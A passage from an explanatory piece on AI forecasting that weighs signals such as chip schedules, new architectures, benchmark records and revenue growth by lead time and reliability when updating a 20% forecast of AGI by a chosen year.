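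The report's description of current abilities also went out of date quickly. It says leading models are still well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Someone who used the report's table six months later without updating it would have been waiting for a warning sign that had already appeared.

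### Which signals deserve the most weight?

The next table compares types of signal by how early they appear and how far they should move a 20% forecast of AGI by a chosen year. The lead times draw on the history of chips, transformers and benchmarks. The reliability ratings and new forecasts are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

| Signal | Likely lead time | Reliability | New forecast |
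|---|---|---|---|
| Chip on its published schedule | One to three years before wide use | High for computing capacity, low for new abilities | 21% |
| Sales or construction far above known plans | Several months to two years | High for capacity, low for new abilities | 23% |
| New architecture tested only in small models | One to four years, if it succeeds | Low, since most never replace existing designs | 21% |
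| New architecture whose advantage grows with size, confirmed by a second laboratory | One to three years | Medium | 27% |
| Benchmark record in line with the trend | A few months to two years | High for similar tasks, low for whole jobs | 21% |
| Unexpected success on long, varied work that is hard to check | Perhaps a few months | Fairly high | 33–43% |
| Faster growth in revenue or use | None for the ability, perhaps a year or more for effects on jobs | High for adoption, low for new abilities | 22% |

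The earliest signals tend to be the least specific. A chip order may come two years before the chips have much effect, but it is almost no help in predicting what the models trained on them will be able to do. A surprising demonstration is much more informative but leaves much less time to prepare. For example, an AI might learn an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a new employee does, which would require the flexible memory that Cremer and Whittlestone identified as a milestone.

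The weights would be different for a forecast about a single occupation. Someone predicting employment in call centres should give adoption far more weight than a new architecture, because existing models can already handle many calls and the main uncertainty is what firms will do with them. Several large firms keeping a voice agent for a year after independent reviewers had checked its mistakes could reasonably double the odds of large job losses, but would hardly change the odds of AGI.
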